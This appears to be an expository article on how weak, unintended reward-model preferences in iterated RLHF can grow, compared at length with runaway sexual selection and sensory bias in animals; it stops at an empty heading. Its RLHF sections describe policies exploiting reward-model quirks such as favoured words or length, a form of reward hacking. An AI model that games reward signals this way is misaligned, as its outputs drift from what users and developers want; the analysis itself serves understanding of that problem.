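# Runaway amplification of weak reward model preferences during iterated reinforcement learning

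## The training loop and what runaway growth would mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model in training is called the policy, which here means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the method's rise to work from 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. Later work on language models followed the approach OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022.

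Suppose a reward model gives slightly higher scores to answers that contain the word "notably". The word is harmless, but nobody asked for it. Before training, 2% of the policy's answers contain it. Training raises that share a little because those answers get more reward. The developers then collect comparisons on the new answers, fit a new reward model and train again. The share might level off at 5%, or it might climb until nearly every answer contains the word. The word's spread might also make the next reward model reward it more strongly than the last one did, which would speed up the spread. The question is which of these happens, and under what conditions. This matters in practice because OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar habit, with creature words, in released models.

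### One round of training

RLHF usually starts from a model trained with supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each round of RLHF then has four steps.

The policy first generates two or more answers to each prompt in a large set. Sampling is random, so the answers differ in wording, length and tone.

Raters, who may be paid workers, users or another language model, then mark which answer in each pair is better. The label is only relative. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer can be wrong, as long as the alternative was worse. Small biases enter at this step. Lambert's list includes raters' preferences for flattery, long answers, certain kinds of formatting and particular openings.

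Next the developers fit the reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability of winning the comparison:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Fitting means adjusting the model until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Only differences matter, and adding 5 to every score would change nothing. If raters pick the answer with "notably" in 52.5% of pairs that are otherwise alike, the fitted difference is the logarithm of 0.525/0.475, or about 0.1. That is the word's reward gap, the difference in average reward between answers with a feature and answers without it. (A feature is any measurable property of an answer.)

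A gap of 0.1 can arise by chance. If raters have no opinion on the word, it will still win 525 or more of 1,000 such pairs about 6% of the time. A reward model is sensitive to many features, so some of them will probably have small gaps that don't reflect any rater's preferences.

The last step trains the policy to earn higher scores, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that samples answers, scores them and shifts probability towards the better-scoring ones in small steps. Without a restraint this tends to end badly, since the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for departing from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another: the logarithm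 of the ratio between an answer's new and old probabilities, averaged over the answers that the new policy produces. The policy then maximizes

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence

where β is the optimization strength. A large β means a weak penalty and a hard push towards reward. (Lambert, like many authors, writes β for the penalty coefficient itself, which is the inverse.) This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full:

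π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(β r(y)) / Z

The probability of each answer y under the best policy π is its probability under the reference policy π₀, multiplied by an exponential of the answer's reward and divided by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one.

If answers with and without "notably" otherwise earn the same rewards, one round multiplies the odds of the word by e^(β × reward gap). With a gap of 0.1 and β = 10, the odds go up by a factor of 2.7, and the share of answers with the word rises from 2% to 5.3%. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly traces how a small shift in labelling affects the Bradley–Terry fit and then the odds of a response after optimization.

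### Starting again

After one round of training, the policy writes differently, so the reward model is scoring answers unlike those in its training data. A standard remedy is to repeat the process. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes an algorithm in which the latest policy generates new pairs, raters label them, a new reward model learns from the labels, and a policy trains against it. This loop could feed runaway growth, but developers adopted it to correct errors, so any theory of runaway growth has to explain why fresh labels would fail to correct them.

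The algorithm leaves three choices open. The new reward model can learn from only the latest comparisons, all comparisons so far, or a sample of each batch. The policy can train against the newest reward model or a combination of all the reward models so far. Each round can start from the original finetuned model, the last policy, or a mixture of the two.

In practice, training can stop far short of the exact solution. Wolf and colleagues use a penalty coefficient of 0.0001, which is an optimization strength of 10,000. At that strength, under the formula, a word with a gap of 0.1 would appear in practically every answer after a single round. The policy stays near its starting point mostly because training stops after 6,000 small steps, so the formula is best read as describing the policy that a round is moving towards.

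According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), RLHF in production is rarely a single pass, and developers update preference data and reward models as they go. Lambert counts five RLHF steps in the published recipe for Meta's Llama 2, and many rounds for leading models by 2026. Some newer recipes use fewer successive versions, training a set of specialist models and merging their skills into one. The number of rounds matters for the "notably" question because a feature that needs ten rounds to take over will not do so in two.

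### Three related methods

Many experiments replace part of this loop with something cheaper.

In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the top one. The policy itself does not change. If the candidates are otherwise equal, even a tiny reward gap can have a large effect. Suppose the reward model slightly favors a word that appears in 2% of answers. With N = 16, at least one candidate contains the word 28% of the time, and such a candidate then wins. Real candidates differ in many ways that affect the score more, so 28% is the extreme case. If the developers then finetune the policy on the winning answers, the method becomes rejection sampling, and the policy itself learns the selected feature.

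Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It inverts the exact solution above to compute rewards from the policy. The implied reward of an answer y is (1/β) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)), plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the policy directly to make the raters' choices more probable. A reward gap still exists, but an experimenter has to compute it from the policy's probabilities. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the implied rewards restart from zero.

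DPO also has an iterative form. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a version in which the developers fit a preference model once, on existing data. In each iteration, the current policy generates several answers per prompt, the preference model picks the best and worst, and the policy trains on that pair. Because the preference model stays fixed, its own preferences cannot grow, however many iterations the system runs.

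Supervised finetuning can also form a loop if each new model learns from the previous model's answers. It trains the model to copy a text, with no rejected answer to move away from. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) contrasts imitation by a fresh model, which loses some of what it copies, with continual DPO, which keeps pushing one model further from where it began.

### Levelling off, saturating, growing without limit

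Amplification is any increase that training causes in a feature. It can end in three ways, and the "notably" arithmetic produces two of them without any change in the reward gap. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain "notably" when β = 10 and every round reaches the exact solution.

| Round | Fixed reference, gap stays at 0.1 | Moving reference, gap stays at 0.1 | Fixed reference, gap widens by 0.1 a round |
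| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 52.7 | 52.7 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

With a fixed reference policy and a constant gap, the word's frequency settles at a new level because every round has the same optimum. With a moving reference, each round's penalty measures only the distance from the last policy, so the word's odds rise by another factor of 2.7 every round and its frequency approaches 100%.

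Length has no such limit. Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 300 words and a standard deviation of 100, and each extra word adds 0.0005 to the reward, so that an answer 100 words longer than its rival wins about 51% of the time. A round at β = 10 then adds 50 words to the average. With a moving reference, each later round adds another 50. In practice, this growth would continue until answers reached the developers' cap on length.

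### Growth of the feature and growth of the preference

The last two columns of the table are identical, even though the reward model's preference for "notably" stays constant in one and is five times as strong by round 5 in the other. Counting the word in the answers is therefore not enough to distinguish the two cases. Acceleration doesn't distinguish them either. Even with a constant gap, the share rises by 3 points in the first round and by almost 24 in the fourth, because odds that multiply at a steady rate produce an S-shaped curve.

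Telling them apart requires measuring the preference itself. For example, experimenters can have each round's reward model score the same pairs of answers, which differ only in the word, and check whether the gap between the two scores has widened. They do this far less often than they count features.

Runaway, a term from evolutionary biology, means that growth feeds itself: more of the feature in the answers strengthens the preference for it, which in turn produces more of the feature. A widening gap alone doesn't establish this, because the gap could also widen if the developers hired new raters who happened to like the word. Runaway growth is possible because the policy writes the answers from which the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) call this dependence "dynamic coupling" in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*.

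But a feature's rise in the policy can either widen or narrow the retrained reward model's gap. The coupling for a feature, k, is how much the gap widens for each unit the feature has risen. If "notably" goes up by 10 percentage points and the next reward model's gap widens by 0.05, then k is 0.005 per point. If the raters' view of the word stays the same and the new reward model captures it accurately, k is zero. If they tire of the word, k is negative and the loop corrects itself. Runaway growth requires a positive k, and how large it has to be depends on the rest of the set-up.

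### Four facts to check in any training set-up

- Whether the reference policy is fixed. Most implementations compare the policy with one unchanging model, according to Lambert, though some use an earlier checkpoint from the reinforcement learning itself. Gauthier and colleagues likewise assume a fixed base model in their theory and note that practical algorithms can measure the penalty from the previous round's policy. As the table shows, this choice alone can separate a word at 5% from a word at 75%.

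- Whether the labels come from an independent source. Wolf and colleagues have one large reward model play the part of the human raters in every round, so the standard cannot drift. At the other extreme the policy grades its own answers, and *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that language models favour their own outputs when they act as judges. A judge that changes along with the policy offers an obvious way for k to become positive. People fall somewhere in between. Lambert lists it as an open question how labelling answer after answer shifts a rater's own preferences.

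- Whether the feature is bounded. A word's presence stops at 100% of answers, and a flat line there says nothing about the preference underneath, which could still be getting stronger. Length, or the number of compliments in an answer, leaves more room for continued growth to show.

- Whether the outputs still vary. Policies tend to lose variety during reinforcement learning (entropy collapse), and both halves of the loop need it. Optimization can only shift probability between answers that the policy actually produces. The Bradley–Terry fit, for its part, learns about "notably" only from pairs in which one answer has the word and the other lacks it. Once every answer has it, new comparisons contain no information about the word, and raters who have come to hate it have no way to vote against it. The gap in the next reward model then depends on older comparisons, if the developers kept them,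 and otherwise on whatever the model picked up before it saw any labels.

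## Runaway selection in animals: when trait and preference grow together

Ronald Fisher, a British statistician and geneticist, proposed the idea of runaway growth to explain ornaments such as the peacock's tail. Charles Darwin had argued that males evolve these ornaments because females prefer them, but he had no good explanation of where the preference came from. Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, came to doubt that small differences in plumage affected females' choices at all. In a 1915 article and a 1930 book, Fisher argued that the preference evolves alongside the ornament.

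### Fisher's argument

Suppose males with slightly longer tails survive a little better, perhaps because they fly better. Females who happen to choose them have healthier sons, so the habit of choosing long tails spreads. Fisher thought choice would begin with features that were easy to see, which he described in 1915 as "certain conspicuous points which readily attract attention" (quoted in Bailey and Moore, 2012, *Runaway Sexual Selection Without Genetic Correlations*).

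Once many females prefer long tails, a long tail brings a male extra mates whether or not it helps him fly, and tails can evolve past the length that is best for survival. Fisher also argued that the preference itself can keep getting stronger, even if choosy females have no more offspring than other females.

A female with a strong preference for long tails tends to mate with a long-tailed male. Their sons tend to have long tails and their daughters tend to have the preference, but both sexes carry genes for both. A long-tailed male is therefore more likely than a short-tailed one to carry genes for the preference, though he doesn't express them. When females of the next generation choose long-tailed males, they incidentally select the preference genes too (Day, 2000).

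The genes for a trait and the genes for preferring it can sit on different chromosomes. Reproduction reshuffles them in every generation, but mate choice keeps bringing them back together. Biologists call the resulting association linkage disequilibrium. *Assortative Mating Is a Natural Consequence of Heritable Variation in Preferences* (2025) reports simulations in which mate choice alone produced genetic correlations between traits and preferences.

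### Lande's model

Fisher made the argument in words. According to *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* (Mead and Arnold, 2004), theorists could not confirm that a runaway was possible until Russell Lande published a mathematical model in 1981. Lande assumed that many genes of small effect influence both the ornament and the preference. He also assumed that every female mates, that males contribute only genes, and that a female's choice does not affect how many offspring she has.

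The version below uses relative preferences, meaning that each female wants a male who exceeds the average male by some amount. It needs these quantities:

- t is the average size of the male trait, and θ is the size that is best for survival.
- p is the average preference: how far above the average male the most attractive male lies.
- G is the trait variance, counting only the part of the males' variation that they pass on to their offspring.
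- B is the trait–preference covariance, which measures how strongly genes for a large trait and genes for a strong preference occur together.
- b is the strength of sexual selection, the upward push on the trait for each unit of preference.
- c is the strength of natural selection, the pull back towards θ for each unit by which the trait departs from it.

The net push on the trait is

F = b × p − c × (t − θ)

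and in each generation the averages change by

change in t = ½ × G × F

change in p = ½ × B × F

The factor of ½ appears because selection acts on only one sex. The second equation has no term for direct selection on the preference. The preference changes only through B, as a side effect of selection on males, so it doesn't change if B is zero.

Evolution stops when F is zero, which happens everywhere on the line t = θ + (b/c) × p. For any strength of preference, there is an ornament size at which the mating advantage exactly offsets the loss of survival. Because being choosy does not reduce fitness, selection does not move a population along the line, but chance can. Two populations that start out alike can drift to different points on it and end up with different ornaments.

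Whether a population near the line returns to it depends on what one generation does to F. Growth in the trait lowers F by c × ½GF, because survival costs rise. Growth in the preference raises F by b × ½BF. The push therefore strengthens itself if b × B is greater than c × G, or

(B/G) × b > c

Moore, McGlothlin and Wolf (2021) state Lande's condition in this form in *Runaway evolution from male‐male competition*. The ratio B/G is how much the preference increases with each unit increase in the trait.

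If the ratio is 0.3 and sexual selection is twice as strong as natural selection, the product is 0.6, measured in units of c. This is below 1, so the line is stable. If sexual selection is four times as strong, the product is 1.2 and the line is unstable. The table shows populations that start with the trait at its survival optimum and a preference of 1.

| b/c | B/G | Product | Final trait (above θ) | Final preference |
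| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 | no limit | no limit |

With b/c = 2, one unit of preference can support two units of ornament. Those two units bring 0.6 units of new preference, which supports another 1.2 units of ornament, which brings another 0.36 units of preference. Each addition is 0.6 times the one before, so the total is finite. If that factor were 1.2, each addition would be larger than the one before.

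In the middle rows, the preference grows by a factor of 2.5 or even 10, but the process still levels off. A growing preference is therefore weak evidence of a runaway unless someone has also shown that the feedback is strong enough to sustain one.

The process can be very slow in this model. Suppose G = 1 and c = 0.02. In the stable case with a product of 0.6, F shrinks by 0.4% a generation and takes about 170 generations to halve. In the unstable case, F grows by 0.2% a generation and takes about 350 generations to double. If a population starts on the other side of an unstable line, its ornaments get ever smaller instead.

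Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, compare relative preferences with absolute and open-ended ones. A female with an absolute preference wants a particular tail length, say 60 cm, whatever the other males look like. Her choice stops favoring longer tails as males approach 60 cm, so the condition for a runaway is much harder to meet. B/G must exceed 1 + c/b, which a ratio of 0.3 can never do. Open-ended preferences, in which a larger trait is always more attractive, have the same threshold as relative ones. Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000) likewise found that open-ended preferences were especially prone to a runaway, whereas absolute preferences required very large differences between females in the trait value they preferred.

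Females often have a reduced version of the male ornament, which is useless or harmful to them. Lande and Arnold also examined whether natural selection against this version could prevent a runaway in males. They found that it slows a runaway but does not change the condition for one to occur, provided the preference is genetically linked to the ornament only through mate choice.

### Kirkpatrick's two-gene model

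Mark Kirkpatrick published a simpler model in 1982. *The Fisher process of sexual selection with the coevolution of preference strength* (Xu, Lerch and Servedio, 2023) describes and extends it. One gene determines whether a male has the ornament, and another determines whether a female prefers it. The ornament lowers a male's survival by a fraction s. Females without the preference mate at random. Females with the preference are 1 + α times as likely to choose an ornamented male as a plain one if they meet one of each.

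This model also has a line of equilibria. Suppose the ornament reduces survival by 10% and choosy females are twice as likely to mate with an ornamented male as with a plain one, so that s = 0.1 and α = 1. The ornament dies out if fewer than s/(α(1 − s)), or 11%, of females are choosy, and becomes universal if more than s(1 + α)/α, or 20%, are choosy. Between these thresholds, each percentage of choosy females has a matching percentage of ornamented males at which both percentages stay constant.

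Mead and Arnold point out that a two-gene model cannot produce a runaway trait, because an ornament that is only present or absent cannot increase further once every male has it. The preference for the ornament can still grow stronger, however. Xu and colleagues added a third gene that sets the strength of the preference, α, along with mutations that keep producing a few plain males. Whenever the ornament could persist, genes for a stronger preference kept displacing genes for a weaker one, with no upper limit, even though nearly every male already had the ornament.

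However, the force behind this is tiny. Even with a high mutation rate and a new preference more than twice as strong as the old one, the new preference took nearly 10,000 generations to take over, which was about the fastest case. In a population of moderate size, chance would probably outweigh the effect. The result also depends on how survival varies with the trait. When the trait varies continuously and has an intermediate optimum, Xu and colleagues found that preference strength generally does not grow without limit. When survival always falls as the trait gets larger, preference strength can grow to an extreme or decline until females mate at random, depending on its initial value.

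### What stops a runaway

Fisher expected the process to reach a limit soon. Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection* reproduces the passage from his 1930 book in which he names two checks. Ornamented males may die so often that their losses cancel their mating advantage. Or deaths may leave so few males for each female that nearly any male can find mates, which would "cut at the root of the process" because being preferred would no longer help a male much.

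In Lande's equations, the first of these checks fails once the line is unstable. The pull of natural selection rises in proportion to the trait's distance from the optimum θ, but the push from the preference rises faster. To stop a runaway, the pull has to rise faster than linearly. Mead and Arnold describe models in which the exponent of the survival function contains the fourth power of the distance instead of the usual square. The pull then depends on the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance makes it eight times as strong instead of twice. Near θ the pull is almost zero, so a runaway starts easily, but it stops once the trait is far enough away for the pull to overcome the push.

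Selection acts directly against the preference because a female who inspects many males spends time, risks meeting predators and may end up without a mate. In the equations, this adds a downward force on p. Even a small force can matter a great deal, because F is zero on the line of equilibria and nothing opposes it. The line collapses to a single equilibrium, and the preference declines until the population reaches it. In some models, that equilibrium has no preference and no exaggerated ornament. Critics of Lande's model raised this early, and Mead and Arnold write that interest in the field waned as a result.

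Later work by Hall and colleagues found that selection against the preference makes a runaway less likely but still possible, provided that preference and ornament are strongly enough correlated among mated pairs. Trait and preference can also cycle. If the line of equilibria is unstable and selection against the preference is weak, both run away quickly until a steep drop in survival stops them. Selection against choosing then slowly weakens the preference, the ornament shrinks with it, and the process begins again.

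A runaway also needs inherited variation. If all males have the same tail, choosing among them changes nothing, and if all females have the same preference, B is zero. Selection tends to use up this variation, but Lande assumed that mutation replaces it as fast as it disappears. Mead and Arnold found mixed evidence for this assumption. Computer simulations suggest that variances and covariances can stay fairly steady in large populations under steady selection but change erratically in small ones.

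### Runaway through social experience

Bailey and Moore added the possibility that a female's preference can depend on the males she has met as well as on her inherited genes. They write her preference as the sum of a genetic part, an environmental part, and Ψ × t′, where t′ is the trait of a male she encounters. The coefficient Ψ (psi) is positive if meeting showy males makes females more demanding, and negative if it makes them less so.

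When selection enlarges the trait, the average female now meets showier males, and her preference shifts by Ψ for each unit. This adds to whatever the genes contribute, so the condition for a runaway becomes

(B/G + Ψ) × b > c

A Ψ of 0.3 with no genetic covariance has the same effect as a covariance ratio of 0.3 with no learning. Experience changes only whether a population returns to the line of equilibria. The line itself doesn't move, because experience doesn't alter the balance between mating success and survival.

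This removes a difficulty in Fisher's account of how runaway selection begins. At the start, females have not yet been choosing mates by the trait, so their choices cannot have built up a genetic correlation between trait and preference. If natural selection favors a slightly larger trait and Ψ is positive, the preference rises anyway, and a genetic correlation can follow once females begin to choose.

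Bailey and Moore's example is a field cricket, *Teleogryllus oceanicus*. In some populations, a mutation leaves males with wings that cannot produce song, so the males' genes largely determine how much song a young female hears. Females who have heard more attractive songs become choosier. Estimates of Ψ across populations ranged from about −0.6 to 0.4. If sexual selection is four times as strong as natural selection, any Ψ above 0.25 would be enough for a runaway without genetic covariance. The highest estimates exceed that threshold, while the lowest would strongly suppress a runaway. If sexual selection is only twice as strong, the threshold rises to 0.5, which is above all the estimates. Bailey and Moore knew of only three studies that had estimated Ψ in a sexual selection context, so these numbers mainly show that the mechanism is plausible.

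A preference learned entirely from others can also run away, but it doesn't have to. Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, modelled people who form an ideal after seeing who finds a mate and who fails. If both the choosers' ideal and the ideal that others try to live up to lie between the average trait and the average popular trait, the population stays near the trait that is easiest to express. It leaves that state if choosers are so averse to the traits of people who failed to find a mate that their ideal lies well beyond the popular trait. In one set of conditions that Nakahashi plots, with three choosers for every individual they court, the state is certain to be unstable once the ideal is about 1.35 times as far from the unpopular average as the popular average is.

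Runaway selection doesn't require mate choice either. Moore and colleagues modelled males that fight over females and use a signal, such as horn size, to judge whether a rival is dangerous. If large signals go with large bodies, selection for the signal also makes bodies larger. Larger rivals are more dangerous to fight, which makes an intimidating signal even more valuable. The condition for a runaway has the same form as Lande's, with body size in place of the preference. In their example, all else being equal, a covariance of 0.4 between signal and body size led to an equilibrium and a covariance of 0.8 led to a runaway. In both Lande's model and this one, the source of selection changes along with the trait it acts on.

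### A simulated test of Lande's condition

Roff and Fairbairn (2014), in *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating*, tested Lande's condition in simulated populations of 10,000 animals, with 100 genes each for the trait and the preference. They let variances and correlations evolve instead of holding them constant. They also limited each female to inspecting at most 5, 20 or 100 males. Females in Lande's model can in effect survey every male in the population, but in the 20 species for which they found field data, the average was 4.5 males and the median 2.9. They ran each population for 10,000 generations and checked throughout whether its current variances met Lande's condition.

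With absolute preferences, which have a stricter threshold for runaway, the condition predicted no runaway in any population, and none occurred. The averages ended about half a standard deviation from where they started.

With relative preferences and no natural selection on males, the condition predicted a runaway every time, and one occurred every time. This test is less demanding than it sounds, because any positive covariance satisfies the condition when c is zero, and even without covariance the trait will grow as long as females keep preferring above-average males. The trait moved by 167 standard deviations and the preference by only 3, while the genetic correlation between them stayed close to zero. Most of the trait's growth seems to come from a fairly steady preference for "more than the average" while the average rose.

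The condition predicted runaways least accurately when Roff and Fairbairn combined relative preferences with natural selection. When females could inspect only 5 males, it predicted some runaways among the choosiest females, but none occurred. When females could inspect 20 or 100, it predicted a runaway in 15% of the parameter combinations, but the trait escaped in every combination. The trait moved by 6.6 standard deviations, while the preference moved by half a standard deviation. Roff and Fairbairn stopped each run when fewer than 1% of males survived, and they allow that an infinitely large population might eventually have reached an equilibrium. So even here, the trait may have been moving under a nearly constant preference toward a distant equilibrium that no real population could survive to reach.

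In most of the simulations, the genetic correlation stayed below 0.2. Lande's ratio equals this correlation times the square root of the ratio of preference variance to trait variance. With equal variances, a correlation of 0.2 gives a ratio of 0.2, and sexual selection would have to be more than five times as strong as natural selection for runaway to occur. If the preference variance were four times the trait variance, the ratio would be 0.4 and sexual selection would have to be more than 2.5 times as strong. High correlations appeared mainly when females were very choosy, differed greatly from each other and could inspect up to 100 males. Roff and Fairbairn consider that combination highly unlikely in nature and conclude that rapid joint evolution is rare, and most likely in species whose males gather to display.

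### Genetic correlations in real animals

Breeding experiments can directly test whether trait and preference are genetically correlated, by selecting only on the male trait and checking whether the females' preference also shifts. Wilkinson and Reillo ran this test in 1994 on stalk-eyed flies, whose eyes sit at the ends of long stalks. In lines bred for short eye spans, females came to prefer males with short eye spans. Mead and Arnold list this experiment among several studies of the correlation, including one by Bakker (1993) that found a positive genetic correlation in sticklebacks.

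The evidence across species is much weaker. *The dilemma of Fisherian sexual selection* (Greenfield et al., 2014) combined the published studies in a meta-analysis and found a significant positive correlation between trait and preference in fewer than 20% of the species. The weighted average correlation was only slightly above zero, and no thorough study that covered several subgroups of a species found a significant positive correlation.

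A typical case is *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons*, a study of the waxy compounds on the skin of male *Drosophila simulans* fruit flies. The correlations between female preference and male attractiveness were positive at every combination of temperatures, as expected under Fisher's process, but none was statistically significant. This may be because females judge males on several signals at once, which would weaken the correlation with any one of them.

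These results are about as consistent with a weak Fisher process as with no Fisher process. If true correlations are usually below 0.2, as in Roff and Fairbairn's simulations, many studies will fail to detect them. Greenfield and colleagues suggest that the correlation may exist only some of the time, or that something like Fisher's process can operate without it. Bailey and Moore's model describes one way that could happen. The evidence doesn't support the idea that strong correlations are common, and even a positive correlation would establish only one part of Lande's condition. As of 2004, Mead and Arnold could find no measurements of how strongly selection acts directly on preferences.

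Even the simplest step in runaway selection, in which a preference changes the preferred trait, can fail. Roff (2025), in *The evolution of preferred male traits, female preference and the G matrix*, mated females either to males they preferred or to random males. The females preferred males that spent more time calling, which put strong selection on calling time. Calling time didn't change over the experiment, although volume, chirp rate and other parts of the song did.

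### The dispute over a null model

The ornithologist Richard Prum has argued that biologists should treat the Lande–Kirkpatrick process as the null model of sexual selection. On this view, researchers should assume that an ornament is merely attractive until they have evidence that it indicates something useful. The main rival is the "good genes" explanation, in which females prefer ornaments that reveal a male's health or vigor because mating with such males gives them healthier offspring.

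Davis and Arnocky (2022), in *Darwin Versus Wallace*, think evolutionary psychologists should take Prum's proposal more seriously because they too often assume that an attractive trait must signal quality. The peacock's train is the standard example of a costly and honest signal, but it is a doubtful one. Some studies link the number of eyespots on the train to health and mating success. Another study found that body condition was linked to train length but not to eyespot number. The train also doesn't appear to slow the bird down, and most mammals that hunt birds can't see its colors well.

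One objection is that the null model assumes choosing a mate does not lower the chooser's fitness. Nakahashi, citing earlier theory, holds that mate choice cannot evolve if it lowers fitness and brings no compensating benefit, and in most species choosing probably does lower fitness somewhat. Another objection is that the null model and the good genes explanation can both apply. Mead and Arnold argue that wherever females choose on the basis of good genes, a genetic correlation between trait and preference will almost inevitably build up, so both processes run together. Kirkpatrick and Barton argued in 1997 that good genes probably add little, because their effect depends on a long chain from preference to ornament to overall fitness, and any weak link reduces it. Mead and Arnold find this plausible but consider the issue unsettled, since Houle and Kondrashov have countered that animals can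 evolve preferences specific enough to avoid the direct fitness losses from choosing.

A biologist could also accept Prum's null model for every known ornament and still believe that almost none of them ran away, because the Lande–Kirkpatrick model includes stable lines as well as unstable ones. Mead and Arnold suspect that stable outcomes are the usual case in nature because they require less extreme values of the genetic variances and covariances. The model also doesn't explain why females had any preference to begin with. Davis and Arnocky mention perceptual biases that predate the ornament as a possible explanation.

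## Sensory bias: preferences that exist before the trait

The Lande–Kirkpatrick model starts with females who already prefer an ornament. According to the sensory bias hypothesis, that preference comes from responses to certain colors, sounds or shapes that help animals find food or avoid predators. Males later evolve traits that trigger the same responses.

Male fiddler crabs of the species *Uca beebei* sometimes build mud pillars at the entrances of their burrows. Females looking for a mate have to cross open ground, where predators can catch them, and exposed crabs tend to head for upright objects to hide behind. Endler and Basolo (1998), in *Sensory ecology, receiver biases and sexual selection*, describe how a pillar exploits this habit and keeps the female near the male who built it. In guppies, females' mating preference seems to come from feeding. Rodd and colleagues (2002) found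 that an innate attraction to a colored inanimate object explained almost all of the variation they observed in females' choice of mates.

Such a preference can survive even if it sometimes leads to a poor choice of mate. In Lande's model, by contrast, even a small disadvantage from choosing made the preference decline. Michael Ryan, whose frog experiments are described below, argues in Nautilus' *The Mate Selection Trapdoor* that natural selection acts on a female guppy's whole bias towards orange, not just on her taste in males. The bias can persist if it helps her find enough food.

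### What the model predicts

The simplest version of sensory bias is Lande's model with no genetic covariance between trait and preference (B = 0). The preference then stays constant, and the trait stops growing where its survival disadvantage balances its mating advantage. The trait has a limit however strong sexual selection is, because its growth doesn't strengthen the preference. With G = 1 and c = 0.02, as in the earlier examples, the trait gets halfway to that limit in about 70 generations.

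Runaway selection needs a genetic correlation between trait and preference, or a substitute such as learning, while sensory bias needs neither. *Endless forms of sexual selection*, a 2019 review, gives flowers, fruits and warning colors as examples of signals that became exaggerated without a genetically correlated preference. A bee doesn't inherit genes for petals, so its preferences can't become genetically correlated with a flower's appearance in the way a peahen's can with the peacock's tail.

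The hypothesis also predicts that the preference is older than the trait. *How relaxed preferences facilitate the evolution of novel animal signals* (2025) calls this a receiver-first mechanism and contrasts it with a signal-first one, in which the signal changes first and the receivers' responses follow.

Biologists disagree about whether the preference has to stay constant. Endler and Basolo argue that it doesn't, since nervous systems keep evolving as environments change. Fuller, Houle and Travis take a narrower view in their 2005 review of the hypothesis. As Frame and Servedio (2012) explain in *The evolution of preference strength under sensory bias*, the review's definition requires a sensory bias to evolve through natural selection on perception and not through sexual selection. The preference can change on either view, but on the narrower one, the spread of the trait doesn't cause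 the change. This is also the distinction that matters for reward models.

### Swordtails and túngara frogs

Male green swordtails, a freshwater fish, have a "sword", a long colored extension of the lower edge of the tail fin. Basolo (1996), in *The Phylogenetic Distribution of a Female Preference*, sets out three conditions for showing that a preference came before a trait like this. Females of a species with the trait must prefer it, the ancestors of the group must have lacked it, and females of a species that still lacks it must prefer it too.

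Basolo first gave female green swordtails a choice of males and found that they preferred those with longer swords. The genus *Priapella* is thought to be the swordtails' closest relative, and none of its five known species has a sword. Yet *Priapella* females preferred males that experimenters had given artificial swords, according to Macmillan's *The Origin of a Sexually Selected Trait*. Basolo also found a preference for swords in two swordless species from the swordtails' own genus, *Xiphophorus*.

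Basolo adds a fourth condition for showing that the bias is specifically sensory. Some property of the sense organ must predict which trait females will prefer. In 1996 Basolo knew of only one case that met all four conditions, the túngara frog (*Physalaemus pustulosus*), whose males add short notes called chucks to their calls. Ryan and colleagues found that one of the frog's hearing organs is most sensitive at 2,200 Hz, and the chucks appear to have evolved to exploit this. A related species, *P. coloradorum*, has the same peak sensitivity, but its males don't produce chucks or any calls at that frequency. When Ryan and Rand played synthetic calls to *P. coloradorum* females, the females preferred the calls with an added chuck.

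These experiments are good evidence that a preference can exist without the trait. They are much weaker evidence on whether the preference stayed the same once the trait appeared, because each species was tested only as it is today. Comparing the two fish suggests that it changed. In *Evolutionary change in a receiver bias*, Basolo (1998) measured how strongly female green swordtails and female *Priapella olmecae* responded to different sword lengths and body sizes, and found that the bias towards swords had changed in at least one of the two lineages since they split. Only the swordtails also preferred larger bodies, so an old preference for big males cannot by itself explain the preference for swords in *Priapella*.

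Not every relative shares the preference. Basolo (2002), in *Female discrimination against sworded males in a poeciliid fish*, found that females of a more distant relative, *Heterandria bimaculata*, preferred males without swords. Females can therefore be biased against a trait before it appears in their species.

### Hidden preferences in neural networks

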